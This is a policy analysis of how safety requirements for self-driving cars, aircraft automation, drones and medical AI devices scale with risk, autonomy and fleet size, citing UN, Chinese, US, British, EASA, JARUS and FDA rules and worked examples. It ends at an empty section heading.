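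The formal notice of Regulation No. 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping followed the same timetable, with notice on 22 July 2020 and entry into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020). Other reports differ on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month". CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes a UN official who expected January 2027.

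Both sets of rules cover Levels 3 to 5. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system (documented procedures for managing risk throughout the product's life) and submit it to audits. It must also write a safety case that covers all the conditions in which the car will drive itself and is supported by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. After release, it must report serious events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and provide safety data every year. Each car must have a recorder that stores safety data.

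According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told delegates that the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Some of the duties address problems that statistics alone can't solve. The rules assume that a car will not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour, so between software updates it still behaves as it did when the manufacturer tested it. They also require a way to switch off the self-driving system remotely, which could stop a shared fault from causing harm across a fleet. But one mistaken or malicious command could stop every car at once, so the switch needs assurance too.

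An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The first requirement matters most when a car outperforms human drivers on average but has a serious weakness. If a car hardly ever crashes but often drives past stopped school buses, its manufacturer could perhaps claim parity, but would struggle to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. The rules also require cars to obey traffic law.

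Manufacturers have a lot of freedom in choosing the human driver against whom their system is compared. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. A manufacturer could model a reference driver or define how such a driver would behave. The guidance does not favor any approach, but the manufacturer must explain its choice. This flexibility is sensible when the technology varies so much, but two cars that meet the standard might not be equally safe. How rigorous the standard is in practice depends largely on whether the authority reviewing the safety case has the expertise to challenge a weak comparison.

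### What rises with autonomy under the UN rules

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs much more evidence at Level 3, because the safety case and audits apply from that level. Regulators also increase their supervision at Level 3, when the driver stops supervising. A Level 3 car has to manage the handover to a human, while a Level 4 car has to reach safety without a human taking over. To let its cars drive themselves in new conditions, a manufacturer also has to extend its safety case to cover those conditions.

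The required safety level is the same for a Level 3 car that drives itself only on motorways and for a driverless taxi, and it stays the same if either vehicle becomes ten times safer than a human driver. None of the duties that Sandhu and colleagues list becomes stricter as a fleet grows, although a larger fleet will have more events to report.

The International Energy Agency counted about 8,000 private robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and forecasts between 700,000 and three million in major cities by 2035, according to The Straits Times. Even the lower forecast is almost 90 times the 2025 count, so a fault in every car could do almost 90 times as much harm. A regulator could respond by asking for more rigorous assurance when fleets reach set sizes, while leaving the required safety level at parity.

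Regulators may yet do something like this. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### China, the United States and Britain

China has gone furthest in turning the UN template into national law. Its first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). The standard requires a car to be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver doing the same task. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over, and must bring itself to the safest state it can if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. At a UN meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's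 representative said the national rule builds on the draft UN template and adds more detailed provisions.

The United States supported the UN template but had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public how the template might relate to future American rules. In July, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a different approach in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies", things a self-driving car must be able to do, and write a test for each. Morrison said manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The agency hopes to finish before President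 Trump's term ends.

Tests of this kind have an advantage over a general comparison with humans. A school bus test would have caught Waymo's problem however good the company's crash record was. Companies would also know what to aim for, and regulators wouldn't have to judge a long argument written by the company that wants approval. But a pass/fail test gives no information about anything it doesn't cover, and companies can design their cars just to pass it. Once every new car passes, the tests also no longer separate excellent cars from those that barely pass, as has happened with tests of AI models. A safety case can cover more if someone competent examines it, so the two approaches would work well together.

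NHTSA is also removing requirements that make sense only for human drivers. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed how 81 federal vehicle standards apply to new designs such as self-driving cars. In June 2026, the agency proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless cars, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. Morrison said the cars would still have to meet the same performance requirements. Dropping the pedal seems reasonable for a car that no human will ever drive, but it also removes the human backup for the brakes, so under the logic of ISO 26262 the electronics that apply the brakes need the most rigorous development.

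Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instructs the government to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should meet the standard of a careful and competent driver, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim goes beyond parity per mile, because automated cars could be exactly as safe as good drivers and still make the roads more dangerous if they caused a great deal of extra traffic. It therefore gives officials a reason to consider how much automated cars are driven as well as how well each one drives.

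The Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. Vehicles with nobody in charge on board need a licensed operator. Official inspectors can investigate incidents to establish their causes, without assigning blame. As in the UN rules, most of these duties apply because a human is no longer driving, and they don't increase as the vehicle drives better.

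### Lighter rules for Level 2

A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. These systems are outside the scope of the UN rules for self-driving cars. The driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025). In the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the systems "support – but do not replace" the driver. American regulators don't approve Level 2 systems before sale and rely mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Britain's authorisation scheme covers only vehicles that can drive themselves.

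Level 2 has lighter requirements because an attentive driver is expected to catch the system's errors. If drivers do catch most of them, lighter rules make sense, and heavy ones could delay useful features. But the 2018 analysis found that Level 2 hazards have the same ratings as Level 3 hazards when the driver is inattentive. Brewer and colleagues thought it might be prudent to assume that the driver is not engaged unless the car can reliably check.

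Tesla's Autopilot made this controversial. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of nearly three years that identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The agency concluded that Autopilot was too permissive and did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks, and NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced Level 2 system.

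Even so, European rules are becoming more permissive. In January 2026, delegates to the UN working group endorsed changes that would let Level 2 cars overtake and make other manoeuvres without asking the driver to confirm. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, called it "a recipe for disaster" to ask people to watch a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

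The council's objection is consistent with the laboratory research on complacency, though that research doesn't show how many crashes the new rules would cause. Eye tracking is probably better than nothing, since it should at least detect drivers who are reading their phones. But drivers' attention is likely to fade as these systems improve, and the driver will still be the main safeguard under the rules.

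Level 2 systems are also far more common than driverless taxis. China Daily reports that 70.5% of new passenger cars sold in China in the first half of 2026 had them. China also introduced a standard for Level 2 this year, but elsewhere a manufacturer can avoid the stricter rules by calling a very capable system "driver assistance". It would be better to base requirements on how attentive drivers actually are, which manufacturers could measure in ordinary use and report to regulators.

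### Failures that average crash rates missed

European regulators would find it hard to check any of this, because the EU has no central agency that monitors crashes involving automation. American companies have to report such crashes, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used those reports in its July 2026 study of Waymo.

The comparison was difficult mainly because companies report many minor incidents that a human driver would never mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They considered 22% of all crash involvements of Level 4 vehicles to be reportable or possibly reportable, and two-thirds of those happened with no human driver. They divided Waymo's driverless crashes by its mileage and compared the resulting rate with that of police-reported crashes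 of human drivers in the same areas and years, which gave the 68% reduction.

That result would hold even if the researchers misjudged many crashes. They would have to have missed about two-thirds of the crashes that belonged in the count for Waymo's true rate to equal the human rate. If the 22% figure is typical of Waymo's driverless cars, the correct figure would have to be nearly 70% for the rates to match. People also don't report every crash they should, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's real advantage may be larger.

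The figure applies only to Waymo's driverless cars in the places and years studied, not to other companies or later software. It combines crashes of very different severity, and it can't establish a low death rate because that would take far more miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues also call their method unsustainable, because someone has to read every incident description and the number of incidents is growing. So the supervision that works for today's fleet will stop working as the fleet expands, unless companies have to report better data.

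Several of Waymo's problems in 2026 would have been hard to predict from its crash rate. Claims Journal reported in July that the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. NHTSA also told self-driving companies to keep their cars out of the way of emergency services. Morrison pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to move a stranded car. Crash statistics would not include a patient who died after a robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

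These failures, like passing a stopped school bus, barely affect an average, but NHTSA could write a behavioural test for each one. It knows to write those tests only because the failures have already happened on public roads. Regulators will need incident reports to find the next failure, and the more cars a company runs, the sooner it has to find and fix the fault to keep the harm small.

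## Requirements by risk and automation in drones and aircraft

Long before driverless taxis existed, British engineers decided that a machine must be much safer than a human pilot before it may land an airliner.

### Automatic landing

Fog regularly closed British airports, and airlines wanted to land in it. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group, worked with Royal Air Force crews on landing in fog. Its early landings tended to be nose wheel first, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, a participant's history. By October 1958 its aircraft had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings.

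The Air Registration Board, which decided whether British airliners were fit to fly, wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. The figure usually given for pilots at the time is about one in a million, so automatic landing had to be about ten times as safe as landing by a pilot.

The margin makes sense given what automatic landing replaced. In thick fog, pilots usually flew on to a clear airport, which is much safer than trying to land blind. Some landing accidents, such as those that follow a burst tyre, also happen regardless of who is flying. If the automatic system alone had caused one fatal accident in a million landings, it would have added to these, and landing could have become more dangerous than before. Some people also hoped that automatic landing would be safer than landing by pilots. Majendie argued in *Automatic Landing* that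 the technology could improve safety, but Majendie worked for Smiths, a company with an interest in the answer.

Test landings could not show that a system met this standard. Even if all 2,000 had gone perfectly, the rule of three would put the failure rate only below about one in 670, a limit 15,000 times too high. The rest of the assurance had to come from the design. Military aircraft used a single "lane" of equipment, so one fault could disable the whole system. Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith* explains that this was unacceptable for civil use, and that airliners needed several lanes so that a backup could take over.

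Suppose one lane fails in one landing out of 10,000. If two lanes fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million landings. But if 1% of each lane's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both fail together about once in a million landings. That is ten times the rate the board would accept, so an engineer who added a second lane also had to show how little the two lanes shared.

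The board was slower to write down how manufacturers should prove all this. Mayes reported in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts, because the board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for such a new operation. Manufacturers still had to satisfy the board before an aircraft could be certified.

Automatic landing is therefore a good precedent for demanding more than parity, but a weaker one for requirements that keep rising, because the board's figure was strict from the start and did not tighten as the equipment improved.

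### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators later extended this approach to every system on an airliner. Historically, serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set an allowance of one serious accident per ten million flight hours for all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, so each may occur no more than once per billion flight hours.

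Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Development assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
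| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail, but testing can't confirm such low rates for software, so the development assurance level replaces a measured rate. The level determines how rigorously a company must specify, write and check the software. The last column shows how many objectives the company must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

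Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but at Level A someone independent of the developer must check 30 of them, compared with 18 at Level B and five at Level C. Tests must run every statement in the program at Level C, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nobody has measured how much each step up in level reduces the failure rate, so the link between Level A and a failure rate of one in a billion rests largely on engineering judgement and a good record.

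Automation matters because it affects whether a pilot can rescue the aircraft. An autopilot that disconnects at cruising altitude gives the crew more work, but if it fails just before touchdown in fog, the crew may have no time to take over, and the failure could be catastrophic. Car engineers use the same reasoning when they raise a hazard's ASIL rating because no driver can react in time.

The permitted failure rate also depends on the number of people aboard. For the lightest single-engined aeroplanes, US guidance has accepted one catastrophic failure per million hours, a thousand times the limit for airliners. But the limit does not depend on the number of aircraft. If every airliner only just met the limit for all 100 conditions, a world fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have five such accidents annually. A fleet twice as large would have ten and still comply.

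### Three categories of drone

A drone has nobody aboard, so the people at risk are those underneath it and in other aircraft. EU law divides drone flights into three categories according to that risk.

Flights in the open category need no prior approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight, and keep away from crowds. The pilot must also be able to override the drone and take control. The certified category is for the riskiest flights, such as those that carry passengers, and its requirements resemble those for crewed aircraft.

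The specific category covers operations that fall between the open and certified categories, including most deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. An operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), maintained by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), added SORA version 2.5 to the accepted ways of complying with EU law.

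JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per ten million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would be no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aviation, and it says the target is equivalent in all three categories of drone operation. The target is therefore a form of parity, and only the evidence required to show that it is met changes.

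### One delivery drone through SORA

Suppose a company wants to use a drone to deliver spare parts to farms. The drone has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second. The most densely populated land on its route has 400 people per square kilometre.

The company first looks up the ground risk class in a table of sizes, speeds and population densities. Its drone belongs in the column for aircraft of up to three metres and 35 metres per second, and the population density is below 500, so the class is 5. If the company fits a parachute that makes an impact about ten times less likely to kill, it can lower the class to 4.

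The company gets this credit only if it can support the claim. JARUS separates integrity, which is how much a measure reduces risk, from assurance, which is how certain that reduction is. At low assurance, the company declares that the measure works, although the authority may ask for its evidence. At medium assurance, the company supplies evidence, usually from tests or past flights. At high assurance, a competent third party verifies the result. The overall rating, called robustness, is the lower of the two. An excellent parachute supported only by the company's declaration has low robustness and earns no credit.

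The next step in SORA is to grade the risk of meeting another aircraft from a to d. Below 500 feet in uncontrolled rural airspace, the grade is normally b, so an encounter is unlikely but possible. Because the pilot can't see the drone, the company needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft. At this grade, a rapid descent may be enough to avoid them.

Ground class 4 and air class b together give a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) of III, on a scale from I to VI. The SAIL determines the robustness that the company must show for 17 safety objectives. At SAIL III, the company's operating procedures need high robustness and its crew training needs medium robustness. The reliability of the drone's design needs only low robustness, and EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* lets the designer declare compliance.

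If the company sends the same drone over more or fewer people, the requirements change as follows:

| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | With parachute | SAIL | Objectives at high / medium / low robustness | Not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 4 | 3 | II | 0 / 1 / 10 | 6 |
| Under 500 | 5 | 4 | III | 1 / 9 / 6 | 1 |
| Under 5,000 | 6 | 5 | IV | 4 / 12 / 1 | 0 |
| Under 50,000 | 7 | 6 | V | 14 / 3 / 0 | 0 |
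| Over 50,000 | 8 | 7 | VI | 17 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Air risk is normally higher over a town, at class c. This does not change the SAIL in the last three rows, but it does require the company to have a better system for avoiding other aircraft.

When the route moves from farmland to a suburb, ten of the 17 objectives become stricter. For example, the company must now have a third party verify its competence as an operator and provide evidence that the drone's design is reliable. In the EU, EASA also verifies the design at SAIL IV. The drone hasn't changed, but a fall is about ten times as likely to hit someone, so it has to fall about a tenth as often to meet the same target.

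Other inputs can affect the result as much as population does. If the designer raises the drone's top speed to 40 metres per second, the ground class rises by one, even if the company never flies it that fast. In the busiest airspace, the SAIL is VI whatever is on the ground below. A drone of 250 grams or less that flies no faster than 25 metres per second has a ground class of 1, even over a packed stadium.

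SORA also slightly relaxes its requirements for more reliable operations. Every operator has to limit the chance that a drone flies away and crashes outside the planned area. If a crowd of 50,000 is within a kilometre of our delivery route, the measures that contain the drone need high robustness at SAIL II, medium at SAIL III and low at SAIL IV. An operation that has already shown it rarely loses control needs less protection against the consequences, which is reasonable because both safeguards reduce the risk to people outside the planned area.

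### Automation in SORA

SORA's requirements depend on a drone's size, its speed and the people exposed to it much more than on its autonomy. JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation and doesn't use the level as an input. If the delivery company replaced its remote pilot with software that lost control half as often, the SAIL would still be III. In 2023, JARUS published a separate method that grades the automation of functions from manual to fully automatic, but those grades don't affect the SAIL.

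Human supervision can lower the requirements in some steps. A pilot who keeps the drone in sight can lower the air risk by one class, though never to the lowest, and doesn't need a separate system for detecting other aircraft. Observing the ground can also reduce the ground risk class. A company that automates its flights may lose these credits because nobody is watching the drone or the ground, regardless of how capable the software is.

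Some objectives call for automation. At SAIL III and above, the drone must automatically prevent pilot errors from taking it outside its safe flying limits. The method treats human error as one of the main dangers. Several other objectives deal with whether the crew is trained, fit and well coordinated, and these make less sense for a drone with no crew.

There is a good argument for basing requirements on physical properties. Anyone can measure a wingspan, while companies and regulators could argue for months about how autonomous a drone is. A falling drone also hits just as hard whether a person or a program was flying it. This approach is weaker at the lower levels, where a company can put a learned controller in a drone and declare its own compliance with most requirements. At SAIL II, it need not show the authority that the design accounts for system safety and reliability. JARUS partly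 recognises this problem by pointing to extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience.

The SAIL also doesn't account for fleet size. Because the target is a rate per flight hour, a company with one drone can have the same SAIL as a company with 10,000. If each drone flies 1,000 hours a year and only just meets the target, the first company would kill about one person every thousand years and the second about ten people a year. JARUS recommends examining failures that could affect several drones at once when they fly in relation to each other, as in a light show, but drones in an ordinary delivery fleet can also share a software fault.

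### EASA's levels of AI

EASA's plans for artificial intelligence give autonomy a much larger role. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person who decides, and Level 2 systems take decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, people have limited or no ability to intervene in real time.

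FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare their options during a flight, is an example of Level 1. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that its maker insists "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The design does leave the decision to the pilot, but a tired crew could still accept whatever the assistant recommends.

EASA's principle is that assurance should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". If engineers fully and independently check an AI tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If they use the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. This is close to the argument that assurance should grow as the catch rate falls, although it depends on someone finding out whether the checks are real. EASA warns that placing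 a human "in the loop" isn't enough by itself.

EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2, published in March 2024, calls for more rigorous evidence where a failure would be worse, as aviation always has. It also adds trustworthiness objectives as the AI does more. A Level 1 system must give its user suitable explanations, and its developer must show that the training data represent the conditions of use. At Level 2, the developer must also show that people and the system can share work, communicate and hand over tasks safely. At Level 3, there may be nobody to hand over to, and regulators need to know who is responsible for the system's actions.

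These requirements don't depend on whether the AI outperforms a pilot. A Level 1 assistant that becomes twice as accurate stays at Level 1, and under EASA's principle it would need more assurance only if people began to rely on it more or its failures became more harmful.

EASA was still turning these ideas into rules in late 2026. It published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan found that EASA had still not responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, so here too the change is in the evidence required.

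The requirements for Level 3, which has the least human supervision, are the least settled. EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3 in June, along with guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August. EASA can hardly write detailed rules yet, because Level 3 operations barely exist.

### The American proposal for flights out of sight

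American drones must generally stay where a person can see them, and companies that want to fly farther need case-by-case waivers. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules called Part 108 to make such flights routine. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* predicts that this will help with emergency response, farming and the inspection of long pipelines or power lines, because operators would no longer depend on waivers.

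The FAA has repeatedly missed its deadlines. An executive order called for a final rule by 2 April 2026, according to *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (DLA Piper, 2025), and a 2024 law set a later deadline of 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 3 December the White House office that reviews regulations still had the final text, which it had received in July. The rule's details may therefore change.

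The proposed Part 108 assumes a high degree of automation and has no traditional pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for a company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor drones that largely fly themselves. Manufacturers would declare that their designs meet standards the FAA has accepted, without the full certification that an airliner needs.

Pilots of crewed aircraft object most to the proposed right-of-way rules. Under some conditions, an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The proposal would shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from the drone to a human who may not be able to see it. The FAA reopened comments on this in January 2026, and Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later found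 gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. SORA generally makes the drone's operator responsible for avoiding collisions, which seems safer when the drone is small and the other aircraft has people in it.

The proposal has two main tiers, permits and operating certificates. A permit would be quicker to obtain but would limit the size of the fleet, the weight of each drone and the density of the population below. A company with a permit could have up to 100 active drones of up to 55 pounds each for parcel delivery, 25 of up to 110 pounds for aerial surveys, and 25 of up to 1,320 pounds for farming, since a heavy crop sprayer over an empty field endangers few people. To exceed these limits, a company would need an operating certificate, with closer FAA oversight and a formal safety management system. The FAA would also sort the land below into five categories of population density,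 with stricter conditions for the most crowded ones.

Part 108 is unusual in limiting fleet size. SORA, the airliner standards and the UN rules for self-driving cars do not base their requirements on the number of vehicles. Under Part 108, a delivery company would have to provide more assurance as it grew, even if its drones had an excellent record and flew over the same towns.

But the FAA would count each operator's drones, not the copies of the software. If ten companies each flew 100 drones from the same manufacturer, a faulty update could reach all 1,000 while every company stayed within its permit. To cover that risk, the FAA would also have to set stricter requirements for a manufacturer as the number of its drones in service grew.

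## Requirements by risk class and autonomy in medical devices

Medical regulators base their requirements mainly on how badly a patient could be hurt if a product fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages, carry little risk, and most go on sale without a review. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must meet "special controls", requirements that the FDA writes for each type of device. Their makers usually file a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, carry the highest risk and need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials.

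A new type of device has nothing to be equivalent to, so it starts in Class III even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can ask for a "De Novo" classification, which puts the device in Class I or II if FDA decides that lighter controls are enough. Makers of later devices can then file a 510(k) that compares their product with that device.

### The international matrix and the EU's Rule 11

Diagnostic software harms patients mostly through the decisions people base on it. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix that places such software in risk categories, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much decisions depend on the software's output.

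| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it offers background or options that don't require action soon. It drives care if it sorts patients by urgency or helps a clinician reach a diagnosis. In the last column, people act on the output directly.

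The matrix's rows correspond to s in the formula for expected harm, which is the harm from one uncaught error. Its columns correspond roughly to 1 − c, the share of errors that nobody catches. The matrix omits the error rate and the number of patients.

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in Class IIa if clinicians use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is Class I, which needs no outside review. Under the rule, the class of decision-support software depends only on how severe the harm could be, but EU guidance also accounts for the software's role by linking the rule to the IMDRF risk matrix. Category IV in the matrix corresponds to Class III, category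 III to Class IIb, and the two lower categories to Class IIa.

### One image-reading tool in three roles

Suppose a company sells software that examines chest scans for lung cancer, which we will treat as a critical condition. The first version moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. The second recommends a diagnosis, which the radiologist can reject. The third gives patients a result that no clinician has reviewed.

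| Role | Matrix category | EU class | US class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags scans for earlier reading | III | IIb | II |
| Recommends a diagnosis | III | IIb | II |
| Decides without a clinician | IV | III | III, unless FDA grants a De Novo request for Class II |

The first two versions are in the same class, although the second could easily sway a radiologist who would have reached a different conclusion alone. But the evidence requirements increase, which a comparison of classes alone would miss. Under the US special controls, the maker of the first version has to show that radiologists get to urgent scans sooner, while the maker of the second has to show that radiologists read scans better with its help.

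If the second version found twice as many cancers, or if the company sold it to a thousand hospitals instead of one, every entry in its row would stay the same.

### Surgical robots

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for medical robots, from 0 to 5, much like the one for cars. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, adapted Yang's scale and applied it to every surgical robot they could find among FDA's clearances from 2015 to 2023.

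| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists while the surgeon controls every movement | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Proposes plans for the patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Chooses a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 | – |
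| 5 | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | 0 | – |

All 49 robots were in Class II, so autonomy did not predict the class. This result is less striking because Lee and colleagues did not search the database of premarket approvals, where any Class III robot would be. But they also report that FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II, following the precedent of the first one it cleared in 1993.

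Autonomy didn't predict the route to market either. Five robots took the De Novo route, four of them at Level 1. All three Level 3 robots went through the 510(k) process. A robot needs a De Novo request when it is unlike earlier products, which has little to do with how much it does by itself.

The more autonomous robots had clinical data more often. Six of the seven at Levels 2 and 3 had it, compared with 31% at Level 1. If autonomy and clinical data were unrelated, a difference at least this large would occur only about 1% of the time. But seven robots is a small sample, and the difference may be due to the operations they perform rather than their autonomy.

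Lee and colleagues worry about "predicate creep", in which each new robot differs only slightly from the last, but a series of 510(k)s leads to a very different machine without anyone reviewing the whole change. They discuss putting Levels 4 and 5 in Class III, but note that this would require more time and money from companies and could keep smaller companies out.

A rule based on the level alone would work badly, though, because the risk depends on the operation. A Level 1 robot in chest surgery, even with a surgeon controlling every movement, could do far more harm than a Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants. The levels are also open to interpretation. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone for joint replacements at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* describes the same kind of milling as Level 4. If a rule required a clinical trial for Level 4 robots, companies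 would have a strong reason to argue for a lower level.

### An eye test without a clinician

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that works without a clinician's interpretation. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

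*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The company froze the software before the trial, and the clinics' own staff operated it after about four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider and more detailed images, which an expert reading centre graded.

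Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. The researchers had set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance and discussed them with FDA. The sensitivity estimate beat its target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below 85%.

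These targets were much stricter than parity with a typical eye doctor. In three earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but a rule that required only parity could have allowed a system that missed far more disease.

The trial also shows why the source of the evidence matters. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. In clinics, the software missed about 13% of cases instead of 3%, partly because the experts it was compared with had better images.

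IDx-DR entered Class II through the De Novo process, which put a system that decides without a clinician in the same US class as software that reorders a radiologist's queue. This classification is defensible, partly because a positive result only sends the patient to a specialist, who examines the eye before anyone treats it. The software missed 25 people, but it caught all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams, so many patients would realistically go untested without it.

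Later Class II systems have also been backed by substantial evidence. IDx-DR's maker tested a successor with a handheld camera in a new prospective study at eight primary care sites, designed with FDA input, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. A competitor ran three such studies with more than 1,200 patients in total, which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. IDx-DR's maker also accepts contractual liability for its results, which gives it a financial reason to keep looking for errors after release. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

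### Moving to a lower class as experience accumulates

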